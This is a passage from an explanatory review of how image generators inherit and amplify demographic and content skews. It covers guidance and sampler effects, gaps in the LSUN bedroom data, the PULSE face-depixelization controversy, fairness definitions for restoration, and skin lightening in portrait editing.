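Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by colouring handwritten digits red or green, with the red share rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. They trained a model to generate whichever digit was requested. Without extra guidance, the model's colour shares were about 2 percentage points from the training shares. Guidance widened the gap, and about two thirds of the change came between the two lowest guidance strengths. When they guided the same model with a classifier trained on reversed colours,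 the shares moved in the opposite direction. Because the generator was identical in both runs, the guidance must have determined the direction of the shift.

Text-to-image models mostly use classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier. At each step the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

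At w = 1, the guided estimate is the estimate with the prompt. Higher values amplify whatever the prompt changes, including gender. If women appear in 63% of a model's images without a prompt and 55% with a prompt for some occupation, the prompt shifts the output towards men, so stronger guidance reduces the share of women further, even though they were the majority.

This fits what Kim and colleagues found in FLUX.2, a text-to-image model released in 2025. Across 33 occupations, the share of women in its images differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the lowest and highest guidance strengths. Guidance tended to reduce the share of women for occupations that started below about 63% women, and to raise it for those above. As a result, guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96% of cases for occupations that are mostly male in US workforce statistics,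 but in only 40% for those that are mostly female.

Stronger guidance increases the difference between prompted and unprompted images. This shift usually, but not always, favours the larger group. For some occupations, guidance moved the share of women closer to half. Its effect on race followed no simple rule. For instance, white faces became less common among singers.

### The number of steps and the added noise

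Other sampling settings can change the proportions too. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested this on a version of FFHQ in which nearly all young people are women and nearly all old people are men. They trained a model to produce young or old faces on request, then varied only how they sampled from it.

The same trained model could either reduce or amplify the bias linking age and gender. The link was weaker than in the training data with weak guidance and few steps, and stronger with strong guidance. The setting at which reduction turns into amplification is hard to identify because the paper gives the share of faces that fit the pattern as 95% in the text but 99.5% beside the graph.

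The number of steps affected the proportions even with guidance unchanged. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, the share with the stereotypical gender ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. This share kept rising after image quality had stopped improving, and the share of the less common gender fell from about 5% to 1%.

Roos and colleagues suggest that taking few steps causes numerical errors early in sampling, which push some images off the most common paths and towards rarer results. In a test with coloured digits, adding fresh noise in the middle of the process made the output more biased, while adding it at the very beginning or end had no effect. This suggests that such attributes are decided during a limited period, though the explanation is still a hypothesis.

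Zhang and colleagues had noticed a similar effect without guidance. They sampled from their CelebA models with two common methods and found smaller shifts with DDIM. They used DDIM for their main results because they wanted the less biased images, so their figures of 0.71 and 3.25 points are for a good diffusion model with a favourable sampler.

### What prompts add

A text-to-image model produces a different mix of faces for each prompt, whereas an unconditional generator has only one mix. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight text-to-image models to see how much one emotion word changes the mix. They prompted for "a photorealistic portrait of a person", either with no emotion or with one of six, such as "happy" or "angry". A classifier then labelled each face by perceived gender, race and age.

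When the prompt had no emotion word, people aged 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces in six of the eight models. The share of women ranged from 3% in one model to 95% in another. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, and four models produced none in 1,000 images.

Adding an emotion often changed who appeared, as well as their expression. These are averages over the eight models:

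| Group | No emotion word | With emotion word |
|---|---|---|
| White faces, "disgusted" | 49.0% | 81.4% |
| Asian faces, "disgusted" | 26.3% | 2.1% |
| Ages 20–39, "angry" | 80.3% | 40.4% |
| Ages 40–59, "angry" | 7.5% | 53.8% |

Wei and colleagues tested whether the classifier mistook anger for age, since an angry expression creases the face. They requested faces of a stated age, gender and race with each emotion, and the classifier still rarely confused young, middle-aged and old people. The test assumes that the models drew the age requested, but its result makes classifier error a very unlikely explanation for a shift of 46 points.

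The language of a prompt can affect the output as much as its wording. Kolors, a Chinese model, produced 46.2% women for the English prompt and 0.3% for a gender-neutral Chinese one. Three other Chinese models showed no such effect, so it is specific to Kolors. An audit using only English prompts would have rated Kolors's gender balance as one of the best.

Wei and colleagues compared the faces with the world population and with each model's own output for the neutral prompt, not with its training data, so these shifts are not bias shifts in the sense used for CelebA or FFHQ. The audit also used each model's default settings, so it can't separate the effect of guidance from that of associations in the data.

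Roos and colleagues cite an analysis by Seshadri and colleagues in which Stable Diffusion seemed to strongly amplify gender stereotypes. The training captions were detailed, but the test prompts were short and did not mention gender. Once Seshadri and colleagues accounted for this mismatch, much of the apparent amplification disappeared, though some remained.

### What best explains the disagreement

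Guidance can explain why text-to-image systems amplify bias so much more than the models trained on CelebA or FFHQ, but not why Perera and Patel disagree with Zhang and colleagues, since both groups studied unconditional generation.

Differences in model quality are the most likely reason the studies found different shifts. The most extreme race shifts came from diffusion models with very poor FIDs, and Zhang and colleagues saw larger shifts in their weaker model. Differences in measurement also contribute. Perera and Patel compared the photographs' original labels with a classifier's labels for the generated faces, so any classifier error counts as a shift. Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier for both.

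The remaining disagreement about gender is modest. A shift from 55.3% to 58% is larger than the average for clear-cut attributes on CelebA, but a weaker model or a less favourable sampler could explain the difference.

It is still unclear whether diffusion models change the racial proportions of their training data. Zhang and colleagues did not measure race, so their results can't refute the rise from 57.5% to 66% white faces. If weak diffusion models make washed-out faces, as the small one did on CelebA, a classifier might label more of them white, but nobody has tested this. Training a large diffusion model on the controlled racial mixes that Maluleke and colleagues used for GANs, and labelling the training photographs and generated faces in the same way, would answer much of the question.

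Even if the effect is real, it would add little to FFHQ's existing imbalance. In the FairFace experiment, the odds of a face being Black fell by about 30%. The same fall would reduce the share of Black faces in an FFHQ model's output from 4% to just under 3%.

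## Bedroom scenes: what generators inherit and leave out

A bedroom photograph contains many objects, and a generator can omit some and still produce a convincing room. A generator trained on CelebA-HQ or FFHQ can't leave out the face, because it takes up most of every picture. Bedrooms are therefore a good test of what generators leave out altogether.

### Three million bedrooms from Google Images

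Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) built *LSUN* from Google Images, aiming for about a million images per scene category, far more than people could label by hand. Because the search engine limits the number of results per query, they combined each category name with 696 common English adjectives, such as "messy", "spare" and "desolate", and searched every three-day period since 2009 separately. This gave them nearly 100 million image addresses per category. They then removed small images, leaving about 60% of the downloads, but kept duplicates, so a photograph that many websites had copied can appear several times in the training data.

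The images were labelled in rounds by people and a neural network. In each round, Mechanical Turk workers labelled a random sample of 40,000 images. The team trained a classifier on most of those labels and used the rest to set two score thresholds. The classifier accepted every image above the upper threshold, where 95% of the test images were bedrooms, and rejected every image below the lower one, where only 1% of the real bedrooms fell. The images in between went on to the next round, until few enough remained for people to label them all. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes the collection, lists 3,033,042 training images of bedrooms and 300 for validation.

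The 1% of real bedrooms lost in a round are the ones the classifier scores as least like bedrooms, rather than a random sample. If an unusual kind of room makes up 2% of all real bedrooms and every wrongly rejected image is of that kind, a single round removes half of them, and the procedure could run for more than ten rounds. Yu and colleagues don't report what the wrongly rejected images looked like. They had experts check the accepted images, and about 90% of the labels were right, but that check covered object categories such as trains, not bedrooms.

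Yu and colleagues also defined what counted as a bedroom. The workers lived in many countries, and the team was concerned that they might understand a category differently. Every worker therefore received a definition with example pictures, and anyone who got an example wrong had to correct it before continuing. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also applies one group's idea of a bedroom to the whole collection.

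*BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes bedrooms without a bed as extremely rare in LSUN but gives no count. Rooms where people sleep on mats, or on bedding they put away during the day, may also be rare. The search engine, the workers and the classifier could each have excluded them.

### What the search results probably favour

Yu and colleagues document their queries and filters in detail, but not which websites or countries the pictures came from. English queries tend to return pages with English text. Pages that describe a picture as a bedroom often advertise a hotel room, a house, furniture or the photograph itself, and few people publish captioned photographs of their own untidy bedrooms. LSUN therefore probably contains too many tidy, well-lit rooms from richer countries.

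Generated images provide some evidence that many of the bedroom pictures are commercial. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11.4% of the images from a latent diffusion model trained on LSUN's church photographs contained the logo or web address of Shutterstock, a company that sells photographs. The model had learned the watermark from its training pictures as a normal part of a church picture. Yu and colleagues collected the church and bedroom photographs in the same way.

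The evidence on geography is less direct. *GeoDE* (2023), which presents photos of household and other objects from around the world, cites earlier findings that image collections taken from the web come mostly from North America and Western Europe. The same skew is therefore likely in LSUN, but those findings are about other collections.

### Counting objects in generated rooms

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared the contents of 10,000 LSUN bedroom photographs with those of 10,000 generated bedrooms from each of three GANs, WGAN-GP (an early design from 2017), ProGAN and StyleGAN. A segmentation network labelled each pixel as one of 336 classes, such as bed, curtain or person. The researchers then added up the area of each class in each image.

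They summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance, or FSD:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t list the average area of each class in the generated images and the training photographs. The covariances Σ_g and Σ_t measure how much those areas vary and which of them rise and fall together. The formula is the same as for FID, with object areas in place of Inception features. Like FID, FSD therefore gives a better score to a generator that copies its training data, including its skews. Its advantage over FID is that one can trace a difference to a named object.

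| Images compared with LSUN photographs | FSD |
|---|---|
| A second random sample of LSUN photographs | 5.57 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| ProGAN | 85.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |

The first row shows how much difference chance alone produces with 10,000 images. StyleGAN's score is about four times as high, so its rooms differ from the real ones, but far less than the older models' rooms do. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. ProGAN left out many people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture. StyleGAN got the beds, curtains and cushions right but generated too few people, doors and wardrobes.

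Like FID, FSD squares the differences, so losing a rare object barely changes the score. If people cover 0.2% of the pixels and disappear completely, the first term grows only a hundredth as much as it does when beds shrink from 20% of the pixels to 18%, so the class-by-class comparison is more informative than the score.

A drop in the area labeled as people can also have different causes. The area halves if half as many rooms contain people, or if people are equally common but take up half as much of the picture. It may also fall because the generator draws people so badly that the segmentation network labels them as something else.

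### Finding out how people disappear

To see what happens to the missing objects, Bau and colleagues tried to make ProGAN reproduce real photographs that contain them. Searching for the random vector z whose image is closest to the photograph fails for a network as deep as ProGAN. The search could not recover even images that ProGAN itself had made, so a person missing from a reproduction could be the fault of the search.

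They therefore split the generator into a few early layers and a longer final part, G_f. The early layers turn z into an intermediate set of numbers, r, and G_f turns r into the image. Any image the whole generator can make, G_f can make too, so an image that is beyond G_f is also beyond the generator. This leaves an easier problem:

x′ = G_f(r*), where r* is the r that makes G_f(r) most similar to the photograph x

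Bau and colleagues trained a second network to run the generator backwards one layer at a time. This network supplies a first guess for z, and the search then makes small adjustments to the output of each early layer. On generated images, this method reproduced the original almost perfectly.

When ProGAN reconstructed photographs of real bedrooms, it left out people and some furniture. It filled the space as if they had never been in the room, rather than drawing them badly. In its reconstruction of a photograph of a dining table, the white tablecloth and table looked like a bed with a white sheet. Face-editing tools similarly fill gaps with whatever is common in their training data.

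This makes it unlikely that the count is low because people were drawn badly and then misread, but it doesn't quite prove that ProGAN can't draw people. The search stays close to its first guess, and Bau and colleagues could measure its accuracy only on generated images, which the generator can by definition produce. The paper also shows only a few reconstructions of people, without a count.

Rarity is not the whole reason for such omissions. In LSUN's church scenes, people are more common than fountains, yet ProGAN neglected the people. Bau and colleagues leave the cause open. The formula for the best possible discriminator, p / (p + q), suggests one. Suppose that people appear in 2% of real bedrooms and in none of the generated ones. A generated room without people then scores

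0.98 / (0.98 + 1.00) = 49.5%

which is hardly below the 50% that a perfect generator would get. A clumsily drawn person, on the other hand, is easy to recognise as fake and scores close to zero. Until the generator can draw people well, training will push it to leave them out.

This could also explain why GANs that dropped people from bedrooms kept racial proportions in portraits. A face generator has to draw a face every time, and a darker face is not much harder to draw than a lighter one. A person in a bedroom is a separate, optional object that is difficult to draw.

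### Newer GANs and diffusion models

Later GANs generated better bedroom images without clearly covering more of the data. Epstein and colleagues compared their model, BlobGAN, with StyleGAN2 on recall, the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated images. BlobGAN had the better FID (3.43 against 3.85) but a slightly lower recall (0.446 against 0.449). They suggest that BlobGAN may reject "unconventional or malformed scenes". The difference in recall is too small to support much of a conclusion, and neither metric shows which rooms are missing, but the comparison does show that FID can improve without a gain in variety.

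No one seems to have published a repeat of Bau and colleagues' object count on diffusion models. It would not be hard to do, since *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) compares five GANs and five diffusion models trained on LSUN bedrooms, all with images or trained models available. One could segment 10,000 images from each with the same network and compare the object areas with those in the photographs. Diffusion models would probably leave out fewer kinds of object entirely, because their training penalises them for ignoring part of the data.

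Yoon and colleagues examined bedrooms generated by a diffusion model and judged 12.6% of them to be "broken". They list seven faults, including crooked walls, misshapen beds and distorted faces "of humans or dogs". The model evidently generates people at least sometimes, and some of them are distorted. Yoon and colleagues don't count the faces separately, so it is unclear whether people appear as often as in the photographs.

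Yoon and colleagues wanted to remove the broken images. They labelled about 900 bedrooms themselves, trained classifiers on 200 to 600 of them, and used these to steer the sampling, which cut the share of broken images to 1.36%. If most of the faces such a filter learns from are distorted, it may steer the model away from all faces, and the bedrooms would again have no people in them. They did not test for this.

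### Watermarks, borders and camera positions

In *LPA3D*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN to generate whole rooms in three dimensions. They removed LSUN images that were low-quality or had watermarks or borders, which cut the bedroom set from about 3 million images to 1.1 million. The living room and kitchen sets shrank by a similar proportion. The researchers don't report how many images each filter removed, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common watermarks are.

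Cleaning can also introduce a skew. Yang and colleagues found the low-quality images by "instance selection", which in its usual form discards the images least like the rest. This can remove good photographs of unusual rooms along with the bad photographs.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the remaining pictures into four groups by which corner of the room, relative to the bed, the camera had captured, and some groups were much larger than others. When they trained on the unbalanced photographs, 32.7% of the generated rooms had two beds facing each other. Repeating photographs from the smaller groups until all four were equal in size reduced this to 5.7%. One likely reason is that photographers point the camera at the bed, so a generator with few examples of the opposite view puts a bed there too.

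The exact rates are doubtful, because the paper describes a count of 50 rooms, where each room would change the rate by 2 percentage points. The drop is still large, and it came from an imbalance in the data unrelated to the people who live in the rooms.

### Whose bedrooms are missing?

There seems to be no audit of LSUN by country, income or culture. One would be difficult because each record in TensorFlow's version contains only an identifier and an image. Audits are easier when locations are known. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image collections, matched driving videos from New York to average incomes by ZIP code. The richest 20% of ZIP codes had far more images than the rest, both per square mile and per resident.

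An auditor of LSUN would need a second set of photographs with known origins. The best candidate is Dollar Street, a collection of pictures from homes around the world with each household's income. *GeoDE* reports that Dollar Street has 38,479 images from 63 countries, and *DataComp* (2023), a study of training data for image models, says that it includes homes without internet access. People in those homes are unlikely to have posted photos of their bedrooms on a website where Google could find them.

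*Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested scene classifiers on about 1,200 Dollar Street photographs of bedrooms, bathrooms, kitchens and living rooms, from families with monthly incomes between $27 and $14,753. All of the classifiers did worse on these pictures than on standard test images, and their accuracy was lower for poorer homes. ResNet-50 named the room correctly in 33% of the pictures, compared with 55% on its usual test. For 27% of the images, the classifiers' five best guesses included a label such as "slum", "jail cell" or "landfill".

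These classifiers had learned from Places, an earlier scene collection. Yu and colleagues took their list of adjectives from Places and based their labelling page on it. The classifiers that sorted LSUN were of a similar type, and their first rounds used features from AlexNet, which classified only 21% of the Dollar Street rooms correctly in Greene and colleagues' test. It is therefore plausible that LSUN's classifiers rejected bedrooms from poorer homes. But Yu and colleagues retrained them on fresh labels in every round, and nobody has tested them on such rooms.

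Greene and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from 2023, on Dollar Street and on about 1,000 pictures from the rental site Airbnb. They grouped countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy:

| Development level of the country | Dollar Street rooms named correctly | Airbnb rooms named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 79% |
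| Medium | 56% | 80% |
| High | 79% | 81% |
| Very high | 91% | 82% |

The gap between countries almost disappears on Airbnb, where hosts photograph rooms to attract paying guests. An audit that only counted images by country could therefore miss a skew by income. For example, LSUN might contain many bedrooms from Kenya or Bangladesh, but nearly all of them might be in hotels.

*DIG In* (2023) compares the output of text-to-image models with real photographs from each world region. One of its measures is coverage, the share of real photographs that have a generated image close to them. An auditor could adapt this to bedrooms by calculating the coverage of Dollar Street rooms at each income level twice, first with a sample of LSUN photographs and then with the same number of generated images. If, for example, LSUN covered 80% of rich bedrooms and 40% of poor ones, the skew would be in the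 data. If the generator covered only 25% of the poor ones, it would have made the skew worse.

The comparison relies on a network to measure how similar images are, and that network may be poor at telling low-income rooms apart. The results also depend on the choice of reference photographs. *DIG In* reports that adding a region to the prompt improved the results for Africa when Dollar Street was the reference, and attributes this partly to Dollar Street's focus on remote, low-income places.

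There are also few suitable pictures. If a quarter of the 1,200 rooms used by Greene and colleagues are bedrooms, four income groups would have about 75 each, and a difference in coverage between two groups would have to exceed roughly 16 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A sample this size could detect a gap like the one in the example, but not a small one.

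## What happens when a biased face generator is put to use

In June 2020, someone gave a pixelated picture of Barack Obama to an online tool called Face Depixelizer, and it returned a sharp portrait of a white man. According to Vice, the tool also turned pixelated pictures of the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the actress Lucy Liu into portraits of white women.

The tool ran an algorithm that Menon, Damian and colleagues had introduced in *PULSE* (2020). Given a blurred photograph, PULSE searches a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ for an invented face that, when shrunk, looks like the photograph, so it cannot recover the person who was photographed.

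### How PULSE finds a face

PULSE enlarges a 16×16 picture to 1024×1024, so each original pixel becomes 4,096 new ones. A huge number of different faces would shrink to the same 16×16 picture. Methods trained to minimise the average pixel error blend all these candidates into a blurry face, whereas PULSE searches for a single sharp one.

If G is the generator, z a latent vector, DS the shrinking operation and y the blurred input, PULSE looks for a z that satisfies

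‖DS(G(z)) − y‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. It starts from a random z, generates the face, shrinks it and compares it with the input. It then adjusts z in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. Throughout the search it keeps z on the surface of a sphere. Random vectors with hundreds of entries nearly all have about the same length, so StyleGAN has only learned to draw faces from vectors of that length.

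This procedure does not check whether the new face has the same perceived race, gender or age as the original. Skin colour in a small picture depends on the light as well as the person, so a pale face in shadow can shrink to nearly the same pixels as a dark face in bright light.

### Was it the data or the search?

Menon and colleagues had tested PULSE on CelebA-HQ, whose faces are mostly white, and had not noticed the problem. Sachit Menon, who is Indian, said in The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) that the tool often made him white too. The team then ran PULSE five times on each of 100 FairFace photographs per group and added the results to the paper:

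| Perceived race | PULSE found a match |
|---|---|
| Black | 79.2% |
| White | 83.4% |
| East Asian | 87.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 87.0% |
| Indian | 87.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 87.4% |
| Latino | 90.2% |

A match in these figures means only that the new face matches the input when shrunk, so the white face generated from Obama's photo counts as a success. White faces also had the second-lowest match rate, so trouble finding a match can't be the main reason the results were so often white. Menon and colleagues came to the same conclusion.

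They also tried spheres of different sizes and many more random starting points, and report that neither change had an effect. The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN itself. They cite an analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian.

In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann describes using the same StyleGAN model as PULSE with a different search, which produced more non-white faces from the same pixelated photo of Obama. His main change was to start from different random points in latent space. This seems to conflict with the PULSE team's report that more starting points made no difference. Neither side gave counts, and the two searches may have differed in other ways, but Klingemann's pictures do show that the model could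 generate darker faces that matched the pixelated photo.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that such bias matters more in a product than in an academic paper. Timnit Gebru, who studies algorithmic bias, objected to treating the harm as only a dataset problem. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that the failure to test the tool on people of colour was astounding. That criticism holds whichever technical explanation is right, because a few test photographs would have revealed the problem.

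### Picking the likeliest face or drawing one at random

A calculation shows how data and search method work together. Suppose that a blurred picture is five times as likely to come from a Black face as from a white one. About 4% of FFHQ's faces are Black and 69% are white. Leaving aside the other 27%, the probability that the picture shows a Black person is

P(Black | picture) = (0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.69 × 1) = 0.20 / 0.89 ≈ 22%

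The picture alone clearly suggests a Black face, but FFHQ has 17 white faces for every Black one, so a white face is still more likely. A method that always picks the most likely group therefore returns a white face for every picture of this kind. Posterior sampling, which picks a group at random in proportion to its probability, returns a Black face 22% of the time.

Drawing at random is less accurate overall than always choosing white. Of 1,000 such pictures, about 225 would show Black people and 775 white people. Always choosing white would get 775 right, while drawing at random would get about 650 right. A developer who compares the methods by accuracy alone will therefore prefer the one that never returns a Black face.

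The 4% is also specific to FFHQ and has no particular connection to the people who use the tool. If half of the users' pictures showed Black people and half showed white people, the same blurred picture would have an 83% probability of showing a Black person.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested the effect of the search on cats and dogs, which are easier to label than race. They trained a StyleGAN2 on 20% cats and 80% dogs, then gave PULSE and posterior sampling the same shrunken photographs of 125 cats and 500 dogs. A classifier counted the animals that came back as the wrong species:

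| Input size | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Sampling: cats wrong | Sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |
| 2×2 | 104 | 44 | 97 | 81 |
| 4×4 | 110 | 25 | 94 | 110 |
| 8×8 | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |

At 8×8 resolution, PULSE turned 81% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats. It behaved much as if it were picking the likelier species, although it has no step that does this. Sampling from the same generator produced more errors in total, but roughly as many in each direction.

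When Jalal and colleagues trained the generator on 80% cats instead, PULSE got 123 of 125 dogs wrong and only 1 of 500 cats. Both sides of the 2020 dispute were therefore partly right, because the training data determined which species disappeared from the output and PULSE's search method determined how completely.

### PULSE on balanced data

Retraining on balanced faces would remove the bias if skewed data were its only cause. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained PULSE and four other methods twice, once on FairFace and once on a subset that was over 80% white, to imitate CelebA. They then enlarged 1,400 photographs, 200 from each of seven racial categories, from 16×16 to 128×128 pixels and used a classifier to check whether the category had changed.

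| Method | Race changed, skewed training data | Race changed, balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp, which predicts the latent vector directly | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp, a version of pSp designed to be fairer | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM, a diffusion model for restoration | 68% | 36% |

Balanced data helped three of the methods a lot but hardly helped PULSE. Some of the improvement could come from having more images rather than from the balance, because FairFace has about 87,000 training images and the skewed subset only about 20,000.

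The classifier has seven racial categories, so a change from "East Asian" to "Southeast Asian" counts as a change of race. These rates are therefore higher than the rate of errors like the Obama one. The classifier is correct about 71% of the time on FairFace. Laszkiewicz and colleagues reduced the effect of its errors by testing only photographs it had labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel the enlarged versions.

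They also tested the methods on inputs with almost no information. They averaged the faces in each category, shrank the averages to 4×4 pixels and generated 100 faces from each. An ideal sampler would roughly reproduce the proportions of its training data, here a little over 80% white. The published distances from equal shares imply that white faces made up about 71% of the results for posterior sampling, 94% for DDRM and 97% for PULSE. PULSE and DDRM therefore increased the share of white faces relative to the training data, while posterior sampling did not.

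With balanced training data, PULSE returned no white faces from these inputs. Nearly all of its results were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. This is the clearest evidence that the search adds a bias of its own, and that the bias does not always favour white faces. Posterior sampling and DDRM came close to equal shares, except that both still produced far too few Black faces.

### What would count as fair?

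For an unconditional generator, fairness concerns only the proportions of groups in the output. Restoration starts from a photograph of someone, so the result can also misrepresent that person. Jalal and colleagues proposed several definitions of fairness for restoration. Let x be the original face, y its blurred version, x̂ the restored face and c a group.

- **Representation demographic parity:** P(x̂ in c | x in c) is equal for all groups. Black faces stay Black as often as white faces stay white.
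- **Proportional representation:** P(x̂ in c) = P(x in c). The restored faces as a whole have the same mix as the originals.
- **Conditional proportional representation:** P(x̂ in c | y) = P(x in c | y) for every blurred picture y. If 22% of the people who could have produced a given picture are Black, 22% of its restorations are Black.

The first two conflict whenever one group makes up more than half of the faces and the blur makes it impossible to tell that group from the others with certainty. Equal error rates then reduce the majority's share of the output. Suppose that 80% of the originals are white, 20% are Black, and 90% of each group keep their perceived race. White faces that turn Black make up 8% of the total and Black faces that turn white make up 2%, so the output is 74% white.

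Parity also depends on how people are grouped. Restoring a South Asian face as East Asian is an error if the two are separate categories, but a success if both count as Asian. Jalal and colleagues prove that a method that can't perfectly distinguish the two subgroups can't give equal success rates under both groupings.

Their main theorem is that posterior sampling is the only method that satisfies the third definition for every possible grouping. It needs no group labels. It draws each possible original as often as that original would be the source of the blurred picture, so the proportions are correct however anyone later groups the faces. In practice, this requires a generator that has learned the correct distribution. With FFHQ's proportions, a perfect sampler still returns a white face for 78% of the pictures in the example above.

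Jalal and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the definition. It leads to equal numbers of errors in each direction, which is worse for a minority. Of the 1,000 blurred pictures, sampling would turn about 174 Black faces white and 174 white faces Black, which is 78% of the Black people and 22% of the white people.

Their test on FFHQ showed a similar pattern, with groups defined by age and glasses instead of race. Posterior sampling preserved both attributes for 282 of 301 adults without glasses (94%) but for only 5 of 10 children with glasses. Ten children are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

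Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, object that all these definitions treat every result as either right or wrong. A tool that returned the same woman's face for every photograph of a woman, and varied faces for everyone else, would pass. They instead measure how far the distribution of a group's restored faces is from that of its real faces, and call a method fair if this distance is equal for all groups. In one test, old Asian people and other old people scored about equally badly on parity, because almost none of the restored faces in either group kept the group's attributes. The new measure showed that the restorations were worse for the old Asian people.

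This definition has limits too. Ohayon and colleagues prove that no method can reach a distance of zero for every group if the blur makes the groups overlap more than their real faces do. The blurred pictures then don't contain enough information to treat every group perfectly.

### Face restoration in 2025 and 2026

Attributes other than race can also change. *Analyzing and Combating Attribute Bias for Face Restoration* reports that restored faces can differ dramatically from the originals in age and gender, and calls this fatal for uses such as surveillance.

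Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, found a related problem in neural compression, which stores a picture in very few bits and uses a network to fill in the rest. They tested nine models and variants on faces from four racial groups. As the number of bits fell, faces labelled African became lighter, while the other groups changed less. Two standard scores of pixel accuracy were nearly identical for all groups, so the usual tests would not have revealed this bias. The diffusion models had a severe skin-colour bias, but the one GAN-based model did not. A racially balanced training set helped only in some cases.

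Qiu and colleagues measured these changes with classifiers, which make more errors on blurry pictures of some skin colours than of others. But human annotators confirmed that the compression had altered people's features, so classifier error explains only part of the bias.

Some newer restoration tools try to prevent such changes. In *FaiResGAN*, Azzopardi, Greco and Vento (2025) control the composition of the training batches and report that their GAN preserves ethnicity, age and gender better than existing tools. In a user study with 40 people, 70% preferred its pictures, though this doesn't show that the faces are true to the originals.

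*A2BFR* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user describe the missing features in words. The researchers trained their model on 35,000 pairs of pictures derived from FFHQ, each pair showing two faces that differ in one attribute, such as glasses. The model follows such instructions far better than earlier diffusion-based restorers, few of which were built for this. The user's knowledge then replaces the guess from the training data. This is useful for an old family photograph when someone remembers whether their grandfather wore glasses, but in a police investigation it would let an officer add a suspect's features to the face.

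Menon and colleagues described their version of PULSE as "purely an art project" and unsuitable for identifying anyone. Yet *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) proposes restoring faces as a step in searching for people in surveillance images. Its first stage removes noise, and its second generates the missing detail, a process the paper calls hallucination. The paper argues that the first stage keeps the second close to the person's real features. That may hold for mild blur, but if the eyes are only a few pixels apart, the first stage's output is also a guess.

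Generators can also alter skin tone and perceived race in photographs that need no restoration. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) audited general-purpose models that edit portraits according to written instructions. The models lightened the skin of 72–75% of Indian and Black people, compared with 54% of East Asian and 44% of white people. Perceived race changed in 14% of the Indian portraits and 1% of the white ones. Since the models lightened many white faces too, they brighten faces in general, and the gap of about 30 points is better evidence of racial bias than the 75% figure. The GAN that Jain and colleagues used to restyle celebrities also lightened skin. The newer models learned from much more than a single academic collection, so larger and more varied training data have evidently not removed the tendency.

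### Which fake faces pass as real

The Verge notes that people often use StyleGAN faces for fake social media profiles, some of which are easier to spot than others.

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 100 real white faces and 100 white faces made with StyleGAN2 to 124 white adults, and asked them whether each face was human. The participants judged 66% of the generated faces to be human, but 51% of the real ones. Those who made the most errors were also the most confident.

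The faces came from the same set of 400 real and 400 generated faces that the 2026 study of human reliance on AI used. Miller and colleagues also reanalysed older data on the whole set. White generated faces again passed as human more often than real ones, but generated faces of other races did not. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons by Maluleke and colleagues or by Guo and colleagues, where the gap was small or appeared for only some questions. However, the evidence covers only one generator, and the set's creators had left out pictures with obvious flaws.

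In a second experiment, 610 people rated the faces on attributes such as proportion, attractiveness and memorability. They rated the generated faces as more average, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. Participants took these qualities as signs of a real person, although they actually indicated a generated face. A statistical model given the same ratings classified faces as real or generated with 94% accuracy.

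Miller and colleagues suggest that white faces benefit most because the training data contain so many of them. This is plausible, but they did not retrain the generator on a different mix of faces, so their experiment can't confirm it. If they are right, FFHQ's skew toward white faces makes fake white profiles the hardest to recognise.

### Generated faces in face recognition

Developers also use generated faces to train face recognition systems, partly to avoid collecting photographs of real people without consent. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) compared datasets of generated faces with datasets of real ones. The generated faces had about the same mix of gender, ethnicity and age as the generator's training data. Recognition systems trained on them had biases similar to those of systems trained on real photographs, so switching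 to generated faces does not by itself make face recognition fairer.

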